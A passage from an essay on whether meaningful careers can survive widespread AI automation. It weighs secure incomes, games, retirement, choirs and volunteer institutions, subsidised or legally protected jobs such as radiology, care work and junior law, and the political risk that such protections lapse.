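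He also expects young people to work intensely now and enjoy much more leisure later, because learning to use AI early pays so well. This could be a satisfying career, though a short one. But he relies heavily on the example of people who are leading the change, such as his listeners, and he mostly describes the transition. A test subject in a drug trial would have a purpose but probably little chance of advancement.

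Others would be glad to see jobs end if everyone had a secure income. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* that people freed from need could flourish by inventing and playing games. *What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as a serious proposal but objects that games lack real stakes. For example, a warehouse manager finds meaning in logistics because the lorries are real and other people's livelihoods depend on them. The essay also argues that free time is unlikely to turn people into artists or philosophers. More than half of American adults do something artistic, but only 2% centre their lives on it.

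Those figures come from a society in which most adults have jobs, so they may understate what people would do with more time. Retirement is better evidence. Cowen notes that people now spend more years retired, and that British voters like the generous state pension that pays for this. Evidently many people are happy to stop working once their income is secure. But most retirees have a working life behind them, and we know much less about how 20-year-olds would feel about never starting one. The refugee experiment is discouraging on this point, because cash alone raised life satisfaction but did little for depression or self-worth.

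*What Will We Do?* suggests that choirs, sports leagues and volunteer fire brigades could provide some of what work does, such as structure, standards and people to answer to. A person can spend decades getting better at singing and become the person newcomers turn to. That is a career in every sense except pay, so the singer would need another source of income. The essay argues that people usually acquire such commitments when they are young, so societies would have to build these institutions well before the jobs disappear.

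### Jobs kept up by subsidy or rule

Governments could also pay for the jobs themselves. One reason to do so is that, in the refugee experiment, a job improved people's mental health far more than the same amount of cash did. The experiment does not settle whether such jobs could be careers.

Jobs paid for by taxes can be careers. Teachers, judges and army officers have some of the clearest careers there are, with training, promotion and standing that grows with experience. These careers work because a better teacher makes a difference to her pupils. The problem comes when the government pays for a job that no longer needs doing. Suppose the law makes a radiologist look at every X-ray for three minutes even though software reads them better. She could get regular raises and promotions, but becoming a better radiologist would not help any patients, and after a while she might feel like the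 students whose sheets went unread.

Relational work is more promising, because a person can get better at it in ways that others notice. A government that paid for more carers or music teachers would be creating jobs in which experience counts, provided that people wanted humans to do them. A subsidy could also support entry-level jobs. In the law firm example, the state could cover the $130,000 a year that a junior costs beyond the value of her work, much as governments already help pay for training doctors. That makes sense only if clients will still want human partners in ten years.

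Any such career also depends on politics. A student who trains for a protected job is betting that the protection will last long enough to repay the cost of training. If there is a 3% chance each year that a government drops the rule or subsidy, the protection has only about a 30% chance of lasting through a forty-year career.
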